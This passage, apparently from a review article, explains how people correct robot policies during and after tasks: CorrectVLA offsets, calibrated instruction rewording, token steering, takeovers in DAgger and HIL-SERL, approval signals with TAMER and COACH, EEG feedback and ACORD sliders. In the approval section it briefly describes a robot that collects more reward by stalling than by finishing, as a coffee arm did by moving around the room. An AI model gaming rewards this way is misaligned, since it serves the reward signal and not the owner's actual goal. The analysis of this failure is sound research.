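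The percentages are shares of failing instructions (73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5), not of failed attempts. They are very similar for the two models, although a second annotator might have classified some failures differently, especially between the first two kinds. A robot that takes the wrong bowl has misunderstood the task if the instruction described the bowl by its position, and has misperceived the scene if it named the bowl directly.

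In an execution misalignment, the robot has the right object and plan, and only the size of a movement is wrong. Kwon and colleagues reasoned that a small push in the right direction could correct this error, but could not correct a robot that took the wrong bowl or missed a step.

### From a sentence to an offset

Their system, CorrectVLA, adds that push in software. A person watches a recording of one failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small language model, converts each clause into four items:

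(z, −1, more, [1.0, 2.0])

The first is the dimension of movement, here the vertical one. It could also be one of the two horizontal directions, one of three rotations or the gripper. The second is the direction, with −1 for down. The third is the size, and the fourth is the time window in seconds from the start of the attempt. The software then adds an offset, δ (delta), to the policy's action at each moment t:

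a′ = a + δ, where δ = wφ(t)

The number w combines the direction and size of the correction. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1. The language model picks a value within the range. The function φ(t) rises from 0 at the start of the window to 1 and falls back to 0 at the end, so that the arm doesn't jerk. If the policy is moving the gripper down at 0.2 of the largest step and w is −0.6, the gripper moves down at 0.8 when the offset peaks. After the window closes, the policy continues alone from the arm's new position.

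The researchers wrote corrections only for tasks on which the annotator had found an execution misalignment, and reran the failed attempts with the offset. On the 40 tasks that the π0.5 model was trained on, this recovered 65 of 139 failures and raised success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the 90 unfamiliar tasks, it recovered 33 of 328 and raised success from 27.1% to 34.4%. The recovery rate was lower on the unfamiliar tasks mainly because most of those failures were of the other three kinds. Only 64 of the 328 came from instructions with an execution misalignment, and the corrections recovered about half of those.

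A few of these recoveries may have been luck. The policy's actions are partly random, so some failed attempts would have succeeded on a second try without any correction. The researchers did not measure how many. Luck is unlikely to explain the recoveries where the robot failed in the same way every time. On "put the black bowl in the top drawer", for example, a downward offset in the first half second recovered nine of ten failures. The method did worst on "close the top drawer", where each failure was different and no single offset could correct them all.

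The results on a physical arm were clearer. The π0.5 model scored 95% at picking up and placing objects until the researchers moved the robot's base, after which the gripper usually missed. In each of two conditions with a familiar object, the robot succeeded in 10 of 30 trials without correction and in all 30 with it. With a new object, correction raised the number of successes from 2 to 24 of 30. The researchers divided each condition into three runs of ten trials and wrote a one-sentence correction for each failing run, which took 40 to 80 seconds. Two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, stayed at 0 of 30 with correction, because the robot completed at most one step of each and an offset can't supply the missing steps.

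Kwon and colleagues wrote all the corrections themselves and ran no user study. This matters more here than for most methods, because each correction has to include the time of the error. One of their corrections applies from 2.6 to 2.8 seconds into the task. An owner who has just watched an arm miss a mug would know that it should have reached further, but would probably need a timestamped recording to identify a 0.2-second window.

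They also gave the recordings to GPT-5 mini and had it write the corrections, but it recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts at each. They conclude that the person mainly contributes a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. A small model with a simple prompt is a weak test of that conclusion, but they also point to early trials of a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, as a robot policy. It often seemed to understand the task but misjudged how high to lift or when to correct.

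### Rescued failures and broken successes

In these simulations, the software applied a correction only after an attempt had failed. A robot that remembers a correction would normally apply it every time, including when the policy would have succeeded without it. Kwon and colleagues tested that case on one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The correction was to move a little forward and down between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds.

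Without the correction, the robot failed in 9 of 50 episodes and succeeded in 41. The researchers then replayed the correction in all 50. It rescued 5 of the 9 failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes, so the robot succeeded 38 times instead of 41, a net loss of 3. They write the gain from a correction as

gain = pρ − (1 − p)β

where p is the policy's failure rate without help, ρ (rho) is the share of failures that the correction rescues, and β is the share of successes that it breaks. (This β has nothing to do with the reliability number in the noisily rational model.) For the microwave, p is 9/50, ρ is 5/9 and β is 8/41, which gives 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. The correction lowers the success rate from 82% to 76%. If the software had used it only to retry failed attempts, the success rate would have been 46 out of 50, or 92%.

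With these values of ρ and β, the formula gives a break-even failure rate of about 26%. Above that rate, applying the correction every time fixes more failures than it causes. After the move, the policy on the physical arm failed far more often than that. It succeeded at most twice in ten trials in the failing runs, so the correction had almost no successes to break, and the researchers could safely apply it to every trial. When an owner corrects a robot after a rare mistake, there are few failures to fix and many successes that the correction could break. Retrying only after failures avoids this problem in a simulator, but a physical arm that has dropped a mug on the floor can't go back and try again.

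### Deciding when to leave the instruction alone

New wording can do the same kind of damage. A VLA may succeed with one instruction and fail with another that means the same thing, and nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore uses a second model to reword the instructions. Each time the robot is about to plan its next movements, this model takes the camera image and writes a new instruction for the frozen VLA.

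The researchers first trained this model to imitate descriptions of what the robot was doing in recorded videos. A language model then wrote 16 variations on each sequence of instructions, and the researchers tested them all on the robot and kept the one that most improved its success rate. Without this testing, a model trained only on the descriptions improved success in the training environment but lowered it in new ones.

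The trained model can adjust to events during a task. In one trial, the robot had put a green cube in the blue bin, and a person took it out again. Given the original instruction, the VLA picked up the cube and put it in the orange bin. The second model detected that the cube was back on the table and generated the instruction "Put the green block in the blue bin", which the VLA carried out.

To limit the harm from bad rewordings, the researchers trained a predictor to estimate, from the first camera image and the task, how much rewording would change the success rate. They then collected cases in new conditions in which rewording had made things worse, and looked at what the predictor had said about them. Suppose there are 50 such cases, and the predictor gave only five of them a score above 0.2. If the software rewords instructions only when the score is above 0.2, it will go ahead in about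 10% of harmful cases. This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees the rate on average as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the collected ones:

P(score ≥ threshold | rewording does harm) ≤ 10%

With the calibrated threshold, the software reworded an instruction in 9.31% of the simulated cases where doing so would cause harm, down from 38.92%. On a physical arm, the share fell to 2.22%, from 61.11%. The software also missed slightly more of the cases in which rewording would have helped. Overall success in simulation was 70.93% when the software always reworded, 74.96% when it refused to reword wherever the predictor expected harm, and 75.96% with the calibrated threshold, so most of the improvement came from allowing the software to refuse.

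The guarantee limits the share of harmful cases in which the software goes ahead with rewording. It does not mean that nine out of ten rewordings help, because that also depends on how common harmful cases are. Suppose rewording would do harm in 80 cases out of 100 and help in the other 20. At the rates measured in simulation, the software would go ahead in about 7 of the harmful cases and 14 of the helpful ones, so about a third of its rewordings would do harm. The guarantee also does not cover a home that differs from the calibration conditions in some new way.

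Users don't give corrections in this system, but it could screen corrections from users. An owner's rewording might fail for the same reasons as a model's, and a predictor trained on people's sentences could warn the owner before the robot acted on a rewording that was likely to fail.

### Steering towards a different object

CorrectVLA can't correct a robot that reaches for the wrong object, because the right object may be somewhere else next time. A person who watches every attempt can point the robot in the right direction. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) lets people do this with six direction keys instead of sentences.

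The method works on VLAs that generate actions as a language model generates text, one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. The model used, π0-FAST, plans ten time steps at once. It represents the planned movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, which it converts into 8 to 36 tokens, starting with the slowest waves. The early tokens therefore set the general direction, and the later ones add detail. When the user presses "left", the software works out the tokens for a steady movement to the left and puts the first few at the start of the plan. The policy then generates the rest, still using the camera images and the instruction.

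Chan and Kao tested how many tokens to insert by asking the robot to pick up "the block" when there were four, and steering it towards one of them. The robot took the intended block in 38% of trials with one inserted token, and in every trial with two or four. With six, it took the intended block in 94% of trials, followed a less direct path and tended to overshoot, because the policy had less of the movement left to adjust. Inserting two tokens at a later point in the sequence hardly affected which block the robot chose, though it still picked one up.

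In another test, the policy without steering always took the wrong object for two of the commands, which asked for the green cube and the long blue block. When the researchers steered it towards the right block, it succeeded in every trial, and they had to supply less than a quarter of the tokens. The failures look like the perception failures in Kwon and colleagues' work, so a correction during the attempt can fix errors that a stored offset can't.

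Seven people then used the keys on two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time for successful attempts fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the second, it had to swap two sponges using a spare plate, which is difficult for a policy with no memory of where the sponges started. Without steering, the robot made 16.7% of the required moves on average and never finished. The average rose to 93.8% when users kept track of the sponges and steered the robot, leaving the grasping to the policy.

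The researchers compared steering with the policy acting alone but not with plain keyboard control, so part of the improvement may come from having a person at the controls. They argue that a person using only the keys would have slammed the drawer, whereas the policy slowed down and closed it gently. The method also needs a VLA that generates its actions as tokens. Many VLAs, including the π0.5 model that Kwon and colleagues corrected, produce the whole movement at once by other means.

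### Turning an intervention into a condition

An offset that applies at 2.6 seconds will be wrong if the robot is running late or the mug has moved. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) stores the circumstances in which a correction applies instead of its timing. The process starts with a takeover, in which a person controls the robot directly for a time. The person also describes the problem in a sentence, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", and says what type of correction it is. The movement shows a better way to continue from that position, and the sentence identifies which aspect of the movement matters.

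Suppose a robot is putting a mug on the tray of a coffee machine and is about to hit the side of the machine. The person steers the mug clear and explains why. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, picks out the things involved, here the mug, the side of the machine and the tray. The software tracks each one as a set of points in space. The model then writes a short program that computes a *gated cost*:

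C = G × (C_correction + λC_task)

G is the gate, which is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. In this example, it might be 1 when the mug is close to the tray. C_correction measures how far the robot is from satisfying the correction, such as how many centimetres the mug falls short of a 5 cm clearance. C_task keeps the robot working towards the goal, and λ sets the weight of C_task. Without C_task, the robot could satisfy the correction by never approaching the machine.

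The software checks that the program's average G × C_correction is higher just before each recorded takeover than while the person was in control. If this fails for any takeover of the same type, the model revises the program. The threshold for stepping in is the lowest score recorded before any of the takeovers while the gate was open. If the scores ran from 2 to 4 before one takeover and from 3 to 5 before another, the threshold is 2. When the score later rises above 2, the software has the frozen VLA propose several movements, predicts how each would move the mug, and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

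Bahety and colleagues gave the system five to eight corrections per task on three simulated kitchen tasks. It did at least as well as every alternative in the original starting positions, and clearly better with new object positions or in a new kitchen. Retraining the VLA on the same takeovers helped only in the original starting positions. On a physical arm, with three to six corrections per task, the system completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. But with new object positions in a familiar scene, its lead over the uncorrected VLA was not statistically significant.

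On one simulated task with a coffee mug, the system reached 84% success after eight corrections. The retrained VLA reached 28%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it had the same number of corrections or three times as many. In another test, a single takeover taught the system to avoid a machine's steam handle. The researchers then drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the software detected and prevented the collision every time. This test measures how often the software corrects an unsafe approach, but not how often it spoils a safe one, since none of the ten trials began with a safe approach. The success rates on whole tasks reflect both.

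In simulation, the system predicted the results of each movement with the simulator's own physics, so its predictions were unusually good. On the physical arm, it used a simpler model based on grasping. The system can choose only among the movements it is given, so it can't help if the VLA never proposes a good one, although the software can add simple movements in fixed directions. Because the costs are based on positions, it also can't represent a complaint such as "you're squeezing the cup too hard".

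### Replaying, storing and retraining

These systems keep very different things after the task ends:

| System | What remains | What happens next time |
|---|---|---|
| LILAC and token steering | Nothing | The person has to correct the robot again |
| CorrectVLA | An offset and a time window | The software makes the same adjustment at the same moment |
| OopsieRecover | A condition and a cost | The software steps in when the condition recurs |
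| RT-H and Yell At Your Robot | New parameters, after retraining | The policy may issue the correction itself |

Suppose the VLA-driven arm carries coffee over the laptop, and the owner objects. With CorrectVLA, the owner could write "move left more in 1 to 2 seconds", and the arm would swing left on every delivery, wherever the laptop was. A gated cost would refer to the cup and the laptop, and the software would look for both in each new scene. This method could still fail if the vision-language model misidentified a closed laptop as a notebook. With retraining, the network that picks sentences might learn to output "go round the laptop" whenever the camera shows one, but only if the network that moves the arm can already do that.

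Retraining also takes the longest to have an effect, and it can change behaviour that nobody asked to change. After Belkhale and colleagues retrained their model, it got worse at one of the eight tasks. It would grasp a packet of oatmeal and then keep predicting "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common among the corrections. A stored offset or cost is easier to undo, because deleting it leaves the VLA as it was. Removing one correction from a retrained network generally means training it again without that correction.

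There is little direct evidence on which approach works best. Bahety and colleagues compared stored costs with retraining on the same takeovers, and the stored costs transferred better, but retraining methods usually use far more than eight corrections. They also suggest combining the two approaches by training the VLA on the corrected behaviour from OopsieRecover, which would give it many more examples than the person provided.

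### Voice correction in commercial models

Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, four months before the 2.5 version mentioned earlier. It divides the work between two models, as Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 communicates with people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress, and a VLA carries out each step. This division resembles the two networks in Yell At Your Robot, but the model that chooses the instructions is much more capable.

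Users can redirect the robot in everyday language, and it can explain its approach while it acts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* product page. The page does not report how often redirection works or whether the robot keeps a correction for later tasks. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers can stream audio, video or text into the reasoning model, which then calls the VLA or other functions the developer has provided, such as navigation. A spoken correction can therefore change the plan or the instruction for the next step, but it can change something like the arm's top speed only if the developer has provided a function for that.

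The reasoning model also monitors for mistakes itself, with mixed accuracy. It sorted video frames into five levels of task progress correctly 57.4% of the time. When it located the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds. That error may be small enough for moving on to the next step, but it is nearly five times the length of the correction window in the microwave example.

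Another company, Physical Intelligence, calls its π0.7 model "steerable" in the title of the paper introducing it (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Kwon and colleagues list π0.7 with RT-H and Yell At Your Robot among policies trained to follow a person's coaching.

Most people can't yet buy a home robot that runs these Google models. The reasoning model is open to developers, but Google has limited the VLA to early-access partners. A company that builds a product on them will have to decide what the robot remembers. The company could save an owner's remark about the laptop as text and give it to the reasoning model before each delivery. This would require no retraining, and the owner could read, change or delete the remark.

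## Takeovers, approval signals and adjustable settings

Some corrections are hard to put into words. An owner may know how to ease a full cup past a laptop's open lid but be unable to describe the wrist movement, so it is easier to take the controls and demonstrate it. An owner who can see that a delivery is going badly but doesn't know a better route can press a button to disapprove. If the arm is only a little too fast or too high, moving a slider may be enough.

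### Why policies trained on demonstrations drift

Engineers often train a policy by *behavioural cloning*. They record an expert doing the task and train a network to predict the expert's actions from the sensor readings. The network learns only about situations the expert encountered. If every demonstration keeps the cup at least 20 cm from the laptop, a policy that strays to 15 cm has no examples of what to do there. Its predictions are likely to be worse than usual and may move the cup even further from the demonstrated positions.

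These errors grow quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers from a slip. Over a 100-step task, it spends about 5 steps off course on average. Over a 200-step task, it spends about 19, nearly four times as many. If it could recover from each slip within a step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Teaching the policy to recover therefore helps a lot, but a careful expert rarely demonstrates a recovery.

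DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects the missing examples. Engineers train a first policy on demonstrations and let it run while the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. They add these examples to the demonstrations, train a new policy on all of them, and repeat. The data soon include positions 15 cm and 5 cm from the laptop and the way back from each. During data collection, a weighted coin toss at every time step determines whether the robot carries out the expert's action or the policy's.

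This works well when the expert is a computer program, but people find it awkward. *HG-DAgger*, a 2018 paper by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, explains that people rely on feeling how a machine responds. If the coin always gives control to the policy, the expert turns a steering wheel that does nothing. If control keeps switching, the wheel seems to lag and people tend to overcorrect, much as pilots sometimes make an aircraft swing further each time they try to steady it. The recorded actions then no longer show how the person would normally drive. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly from memory, so the same expert may respond differently to the same situation.

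### Letting the person decide when to step in

Kelly and colleagues replaced the coin toss with the person's own judgement. In their human-gated version of DAgger, the policy drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control:

π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

Here π_H is the person, π_N is the current policy, and g is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The person responds to the full situation, x, while the policy has only its sensor readings, o. The software records new training examples only while g is 1, when the person has uninterrupted control.

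The researchers tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car roughly every 30 metres, in a randomly chosen lane. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded actions by a human driver. Each method then trained for five rounds, with about 2,000 new actions in each. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster than ordinary DAgger or further behavioural cloning, and left the road and hit cars less often. Ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth round, the coin toss gave the policy control 56% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to spoil the driver's corrections. They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, where the driver turned the wheel to take over and pressed a button to hand back control.

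Takeovers also show where a person thinks the policy is unreliable. Kelly and colleagues used a group of neural networks as the policy and measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs disagreed. The software logged the uncertainty at the start of each takeover, then set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the log, recorded when the policy was closest to its final form. If there were eight takeovers and the last two began at uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.6. The researchers used this threshold to predict where the finished policy would perform badly. They suggest that a future system could switch to a more cautious program whenever uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

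The method depends on the person noticing danger in time, and the researchers advise against it where people can't react quickly enough. A driver watching for parked cars knows what danger looks like, but the owner of a coffee arm may not realise that the arm is heading for the laptop until the cup is above it. If the owner takes over only then, the policy learns how to move away from the laptop but not how to avoid it in the first place.

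### Combining takeovers with trial and error

DAgger trains a policy to copy the person, so the robot will be clumsy if its teacher is. Reinforcement learning can improve on the teacher, but a robot that starts with random movements may take a very long time to fit a belt round a pulley even once. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches in a system called HIL-SERL.

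Before training, the researchers record 20 to 30 demonstrations and train a classifier to tell from camera images whether the task is complete. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. While the robot practises, a person watches and takes over when necessary with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that can be pushed and twisted in any direction. The software saves the takeovers along with the robot's own attempts, and each batch of training data is half demonstrations and half recent experience. The robot receives an updated policy at regular intervals during the session.

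The software learns which actions lead to success by estimating Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. It moves each estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ (gamma) is a discount slightly below 1. With a discount of 0.9, a movement that reaches the goal in ten steps is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the start. If a takeover shows a way of doing it in five, that is worth about 0.66. If the robot later finds a four-step version by itself, that is worth about 0.73, and the policy shifts towards it. In this way the robot can become faster than the person who taught it.

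Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on tasks such as fitting a timing belt with two arms, assembling parts of a computer and knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the tasks. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies that imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. The researchers found the takeovers crucial on the harder tasks. But a person has to supervise this training, so each new task takes up to an afternoon of somebody's attention, plus the time to record demonstrations and train the classifier.

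The classifier also limits what a takeover can teach. On the desk described earlier, the direct path takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14. If the classifier checks only whether the cup has arrived, the direct path is worth 0.39 and the detour 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. Even if an owner took over and steered round the laptop on every trip, the software would still learn that the direct path is better. A policy trained with human-gated DAgger would copy the detour, because it has no other measure of success. To learn the detour, HIL-SERL would need a classifier that counts crossing the laptop as a failure. Takeovers in HIL-SERL therefore help a robot achieve a goal that an engineer has already defined, but are poorly suited to changing that goal.

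### Takeovers for larger models

Researchers have since applied the same combination to VLAs, which have some of the necessary skills before practice begins. In *ConRFT* (2025), Chen, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA for eight physical tasks, first on demonstrations and then through practice with human takeovers. After 45 to 90 minutes of practice per task, the VLA succeeded in 96.3% of attempts on average. Its success rate was 144% higher in relative terms than that of policies trained only by imitation, and its attempts took about half as long.

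Physical Intelligence tried takeovers on longer jobs with π\*0.6, a VLA it announced in November 2025. A separate network continually estimates how far the robot is from finishing the task. Software uses these estimates to label each of the robot's actions as better or worse than expected, and it labels people's corrections as better. The VLA trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and engineers then set the label to "better" when the robot runs. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

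These results come from different robots and tasks, so we can't tell from them which method makes the best use of a person's time. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method more directly with HIL-SERL, human-gated DAgger and another method, using the same physical arm. Each of the five tasks starts with 20 demonstrations, and the researchers measure both how much people intervene and how often the robot succeeds alone. Both measurements are needed because constant help can make a poor policy look successful. The *ReF-HIL* method shapes the estimates of future reward around actions close to the ones the person chose, since a correction is also informative about similar movements.

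### What people mean by approval

A person who can't steer the robot may still be able to judge its behaviour. The simplest way to use these judgements is to treat each press of a "good" or "bad" button as reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked whether people's rewards mean what such algorithms assume they mean.

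Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. Participants learned from the instructions that these messages were feedback and that they couldn't tell Sophie what to do. All but one taught Sophie the task.

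Many participants tried to give directions anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which could only have meant "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object Sophie had used last. The algorithm ignored the choice of object and credited the reward to what Sophie had just done. Each update moved an estimate 0.3 of the way towards the new evidence, so if Sophie turned towards the shelf and received a reward of 1 meant for the bowl, the estimate for turning would rise from 0 to 0.3. That might help by chance, but if Sophie had just put down the spoon, the same reward would encourage Sophie to do that again.

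People also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly doing the wrong thing. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may want to encourage a learner, or may stop criticising because the robot doesn't visibly react. They propose having the robot undo its last action when it receives a negative reward, to show people that it registered the feedback.

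Because the algorithm adds up future rewards, this generosity can make stalling more rewarding than finishing, as it did for the coffee arm that earned points by moving around the room. If every message had full strength, the average message would be worth 0.698 − 0.302, or about 0.4. Participants sent 0.77 messages per action, so an average action would earn about 0.3. With the study's discount of 0.75, a robot that earned this indefinitely would expect 0.3/(1 − 0.75) = 1.2, more than a single reward of 1 for finishing. In practice, a person would probably stop praising a robot that kept picking up and putting down the same egg.

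Finally, participants changed how they taught. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving feedback. Participants said they gave more once they realised it was working. Standard reinforcement learning benefits most from early rewards, so people gave the most feedback when it was less useful. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects after noticing it made no difference. The study was small and used a cartoon kitchen, and participants had above-average experience with machine learning. People without that experience might take longer to work out what their feedback does.

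### Two ways to interpret "good"

Two later methods, TAMER and COACH, no longer treat approval as ordinary reward, but they interpret it differently from each other. The difference matters when a person's judgement of the same action changes as the robot improves.

In the first week, the arm usually carries the cup straight over the laptop, so the owner presses "good" when it misses the laptop by 2 cm. By the third week, the arm usually leaves a gap of 20 cm, and the owner presses "bad" when it misses by 2 cm.

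TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, assumes that people have already considered an action's consequences when they judge it. A network learns to predict how much the person would approve of each action in each situation, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. Since the robot doesn't add up future approval, it gains nothing by stalling to collect praise. But in the laptop example, TAMER receives contradictory judgements of the same action. One "good" and one "bad" average to zero. If the owner pressed "good" five times in the first week and "bad" once in the third, the average is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, and the near miss still looks like a good choice.

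COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, interprets approval as a comparison with what the robot usually does. The technical name for this is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the actions the current policy would take. Say that going over the laptop is worth 2 to the owner, a near miss 6 and a wide gap 10. In the first week, the arm crosses the laptop 80% of the time and narrowly misses it otherwise, so V is 2.8 and the near miss has an advantage of 6 − 2.8 = +3.2. In the third week, the arm leaves a wide gap 90% of the time and narrowly misses otherwise, so V is 9.6 and the near miss has an advantage of 6 − 9.6 = −3.6. The owner wants the same thing in both weeks, so it makes sense to press "good" for the near miss in the first week and "bad" in the third. COACH makes the near miss more likely after the "good" and less likely after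 the "bad".

MacGlashan and colleagues found evidence for this interpretation in an experiment with human trainers. Whether the trainers responded positively or negatively to a decision depended on the learner's current behaviour, as COACH assumes. The researchers also used COACH to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

The 2006 study suggests that COACH's assumption is incomplete too. As a robot approaches the best behaviour, its usual action has an advantage of zero, so the owner should give less and less feedback. Sophie's teachers gave more as training went on, although they may have stopped later if they had continued with a perfect robot. Their early praise is a bigger problem, because if the owner presses "good" only to be encouraging, COACH makes whatever the arm just did more likely, including moving over the laptop. Neither method can distinguish a "good" meant for the next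 action from one meant for the last. A separate button for directions would avoid that confusion but would make the interface more complicated.

### Reading disapproval from the brain

Pressing a button after every action is tedious, and some people can't press one. Researchers have therefore tried to detect disapproval with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses the brain's response when someone notices a mistake. According to *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots*, researchers have mostly recorded such signals while people watched a robot, sometimes a virtual one, without taking part in the task.

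Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia have tried to learn more from brain signals than whether a person disapproves. Their paper, *Neural Value Alignment*, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026. They recorded EEG while people watched an AI system carry out tasks, and found different patterns when it pursued the wrong goal and when it pursued the right goal in an unexpected way. A "bad" button doesn't distinguish between these errors. The owner's brain should produce the wrong-goal signal if the coffee arm brought tea, and the unexpected-method signal if the arm carried coffee over the laptop. The software could then look for a new goal in the first case, and keep the goal but change the route in the second.

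The self-correcting part of the system has run only in simulation, where it adapted faster than alternatives when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain signals were missing. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the accuracy of the decoding, and the method's usefulness will depend on that accuracy. If software misread even one in ten of the owner's reactions, the arm could abandon a good delivery every morning or two. Surprise also doesn't always mean disapproval, since an owner may be startled by a clever new route and like it.

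### Policies with sliders

Approval and takeovers teach the robot something it didn't know. If designers can anticipate how people's wishes will differ, they can instead train the robot to behave in all of those ways and let each user choose. *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ACORD that does this. The robot works by itself while the user moves sliders to adjust its behaviour, such as how fast it walks.

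Each slider has a position, k, between 0 and 1. The policy receives k as an input, just as it receives the positions of the robot's joints. During training, the software moves the sliders to random positions about twice per attempt, so the policy learns to cope with a change partway through. A second network, W, looks at the measured feature, such as the height of a brush, and guesses where the slider is. The policy's reward at each step depends on three cases:

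- If the robot fails, for example by crashing, it receives a large penalty.
- If it makes no progress on the task, it receives a smaller penalty.
- Otherwise, it receives −log|W − k|, averaged over the sliders.

The last reward is high when the robot's behaviour makes the slider's position easy to guess. If the slider is at 0.8 and the brush height leads W to guess 0.7, the reward is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If W guesses 0.3, the reward is only about 0.7. Both rewards are positive, so a robot that makes progress in the wrong style still does better than one that stops to adjust its style. The designers don't have to know the brush's range in advance, because W's training favours guesses that spread as widely as possible. Ideally, the two ends of the slider come to correspond to the lowest and highest brush heights at which the robot can still do its job.

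Sheidlower and colleagues gave a simulated two-legged walker one slider for speed and another for body angle. Both sliders had the intended effect, and the walker avoided crashing about 94% of the time across many combinations of settings. That rate is good enough for a demonstration but not for a robot near people, and the researchers say that safety-critical uses may need additional methods.

### The painting study

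In the user study, a robot arm traced a house and a heart with a paintbrush. Participants could change the brush's angle and its height, which made the line thicker or thinner. The researchers recruited 24 people and excluded one who ignored the robot. The remaining 23 each tried three kinds of control.

With ACORD, participants moved two sliders on a screen while the arm painted. With shared autonomy, they adjusted height and angle with a handheld controller while the arm continued along the outline, and software nudged the brush towards whichever of six styles they seemed to want. With the fixed policy, they picked one of the same six styles beforehand and could not change it during the painting.

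| | ACORD | Shared autonomy | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that it gave them control | 82% | 73% | 30% |

Participants found the fixed policy much less mentally demanding than ACORD or shared autonomy, but 83% preferred ACORD to it. The Bayes factor for this preference was 17, meaning the data were 17 times as likely if people preferred one of the two as if they had no preference. The study did not establish a preference between ACORD and shared autonomy.

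The fixed policy painted the shapes most consistently, but it covered less of the printed outline than ACORD or shared autonomy because the bristles dragged and shifted the whole painting to one side. People with live control could see this shift and compensate, although the researchers had provided the controls only for style. ACORD was more consistent than shared autonomy overall and on the heart, but less consistent on the house. Some participants also invented styles, making separate brush strokes by moving both of ACORD's sliders quickly, and polka dots by lifting the brush with the controller and letting the assistance lower it again.

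Painting suits this kind of control unusually well because people enjoy experimenting and a bad line does no harm. Several participants said the fixed policy would be ideal for mass production, and making a morning coffee may be more like mass production than art. Some also disliked having to look back and forth between the screen and the arm. Someone using a coffee arm could be looking away from the cup just as it reaches the laptop.

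### Who chooses the sliders

ACORD combines design in advance with specification during operation. Designers choose the sliders and the user sets their values. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed designers would know which aspects of behaviour people care about. If the coffee arm has sliders for speed and height, an owner can make it carry the cup slowly or high over the laptop, but can't make it go round the laptop.

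Designers can offer settings for qualities they don't know how to measure. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2023), Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati let users ask for more or less of a named quality, such as the softness of a robot's movements. The software learns what softness is from video clips that people have ranked from least to most soft, so nobody has to write a formula for it. Across four simulated tasks with nine such attributes, users could get the behaviour they wanted by giving feedback about ten times. Methods that learn from comparisons between pairs of clips needed more than ten times as much feedback. But someone has to name each attribute and rank the clips in advance, so a user who wants something unanticipated is no better off than with ACORD.

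More sliders would let people express more preferences, but would also make the robot harder to use. The painting study had only two sliders. Related methods have learned up to 25 separate settings, and most people would find a panel of 25 sliders too hard to use. Settings can also conflict, as when one slider is set to move the robot forwards and another to move it backwards.

### Effort, delay and duration

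The three methods make different demands on the user and change the robot for different lengths of time:

| Method | What the user does | When behaviour changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
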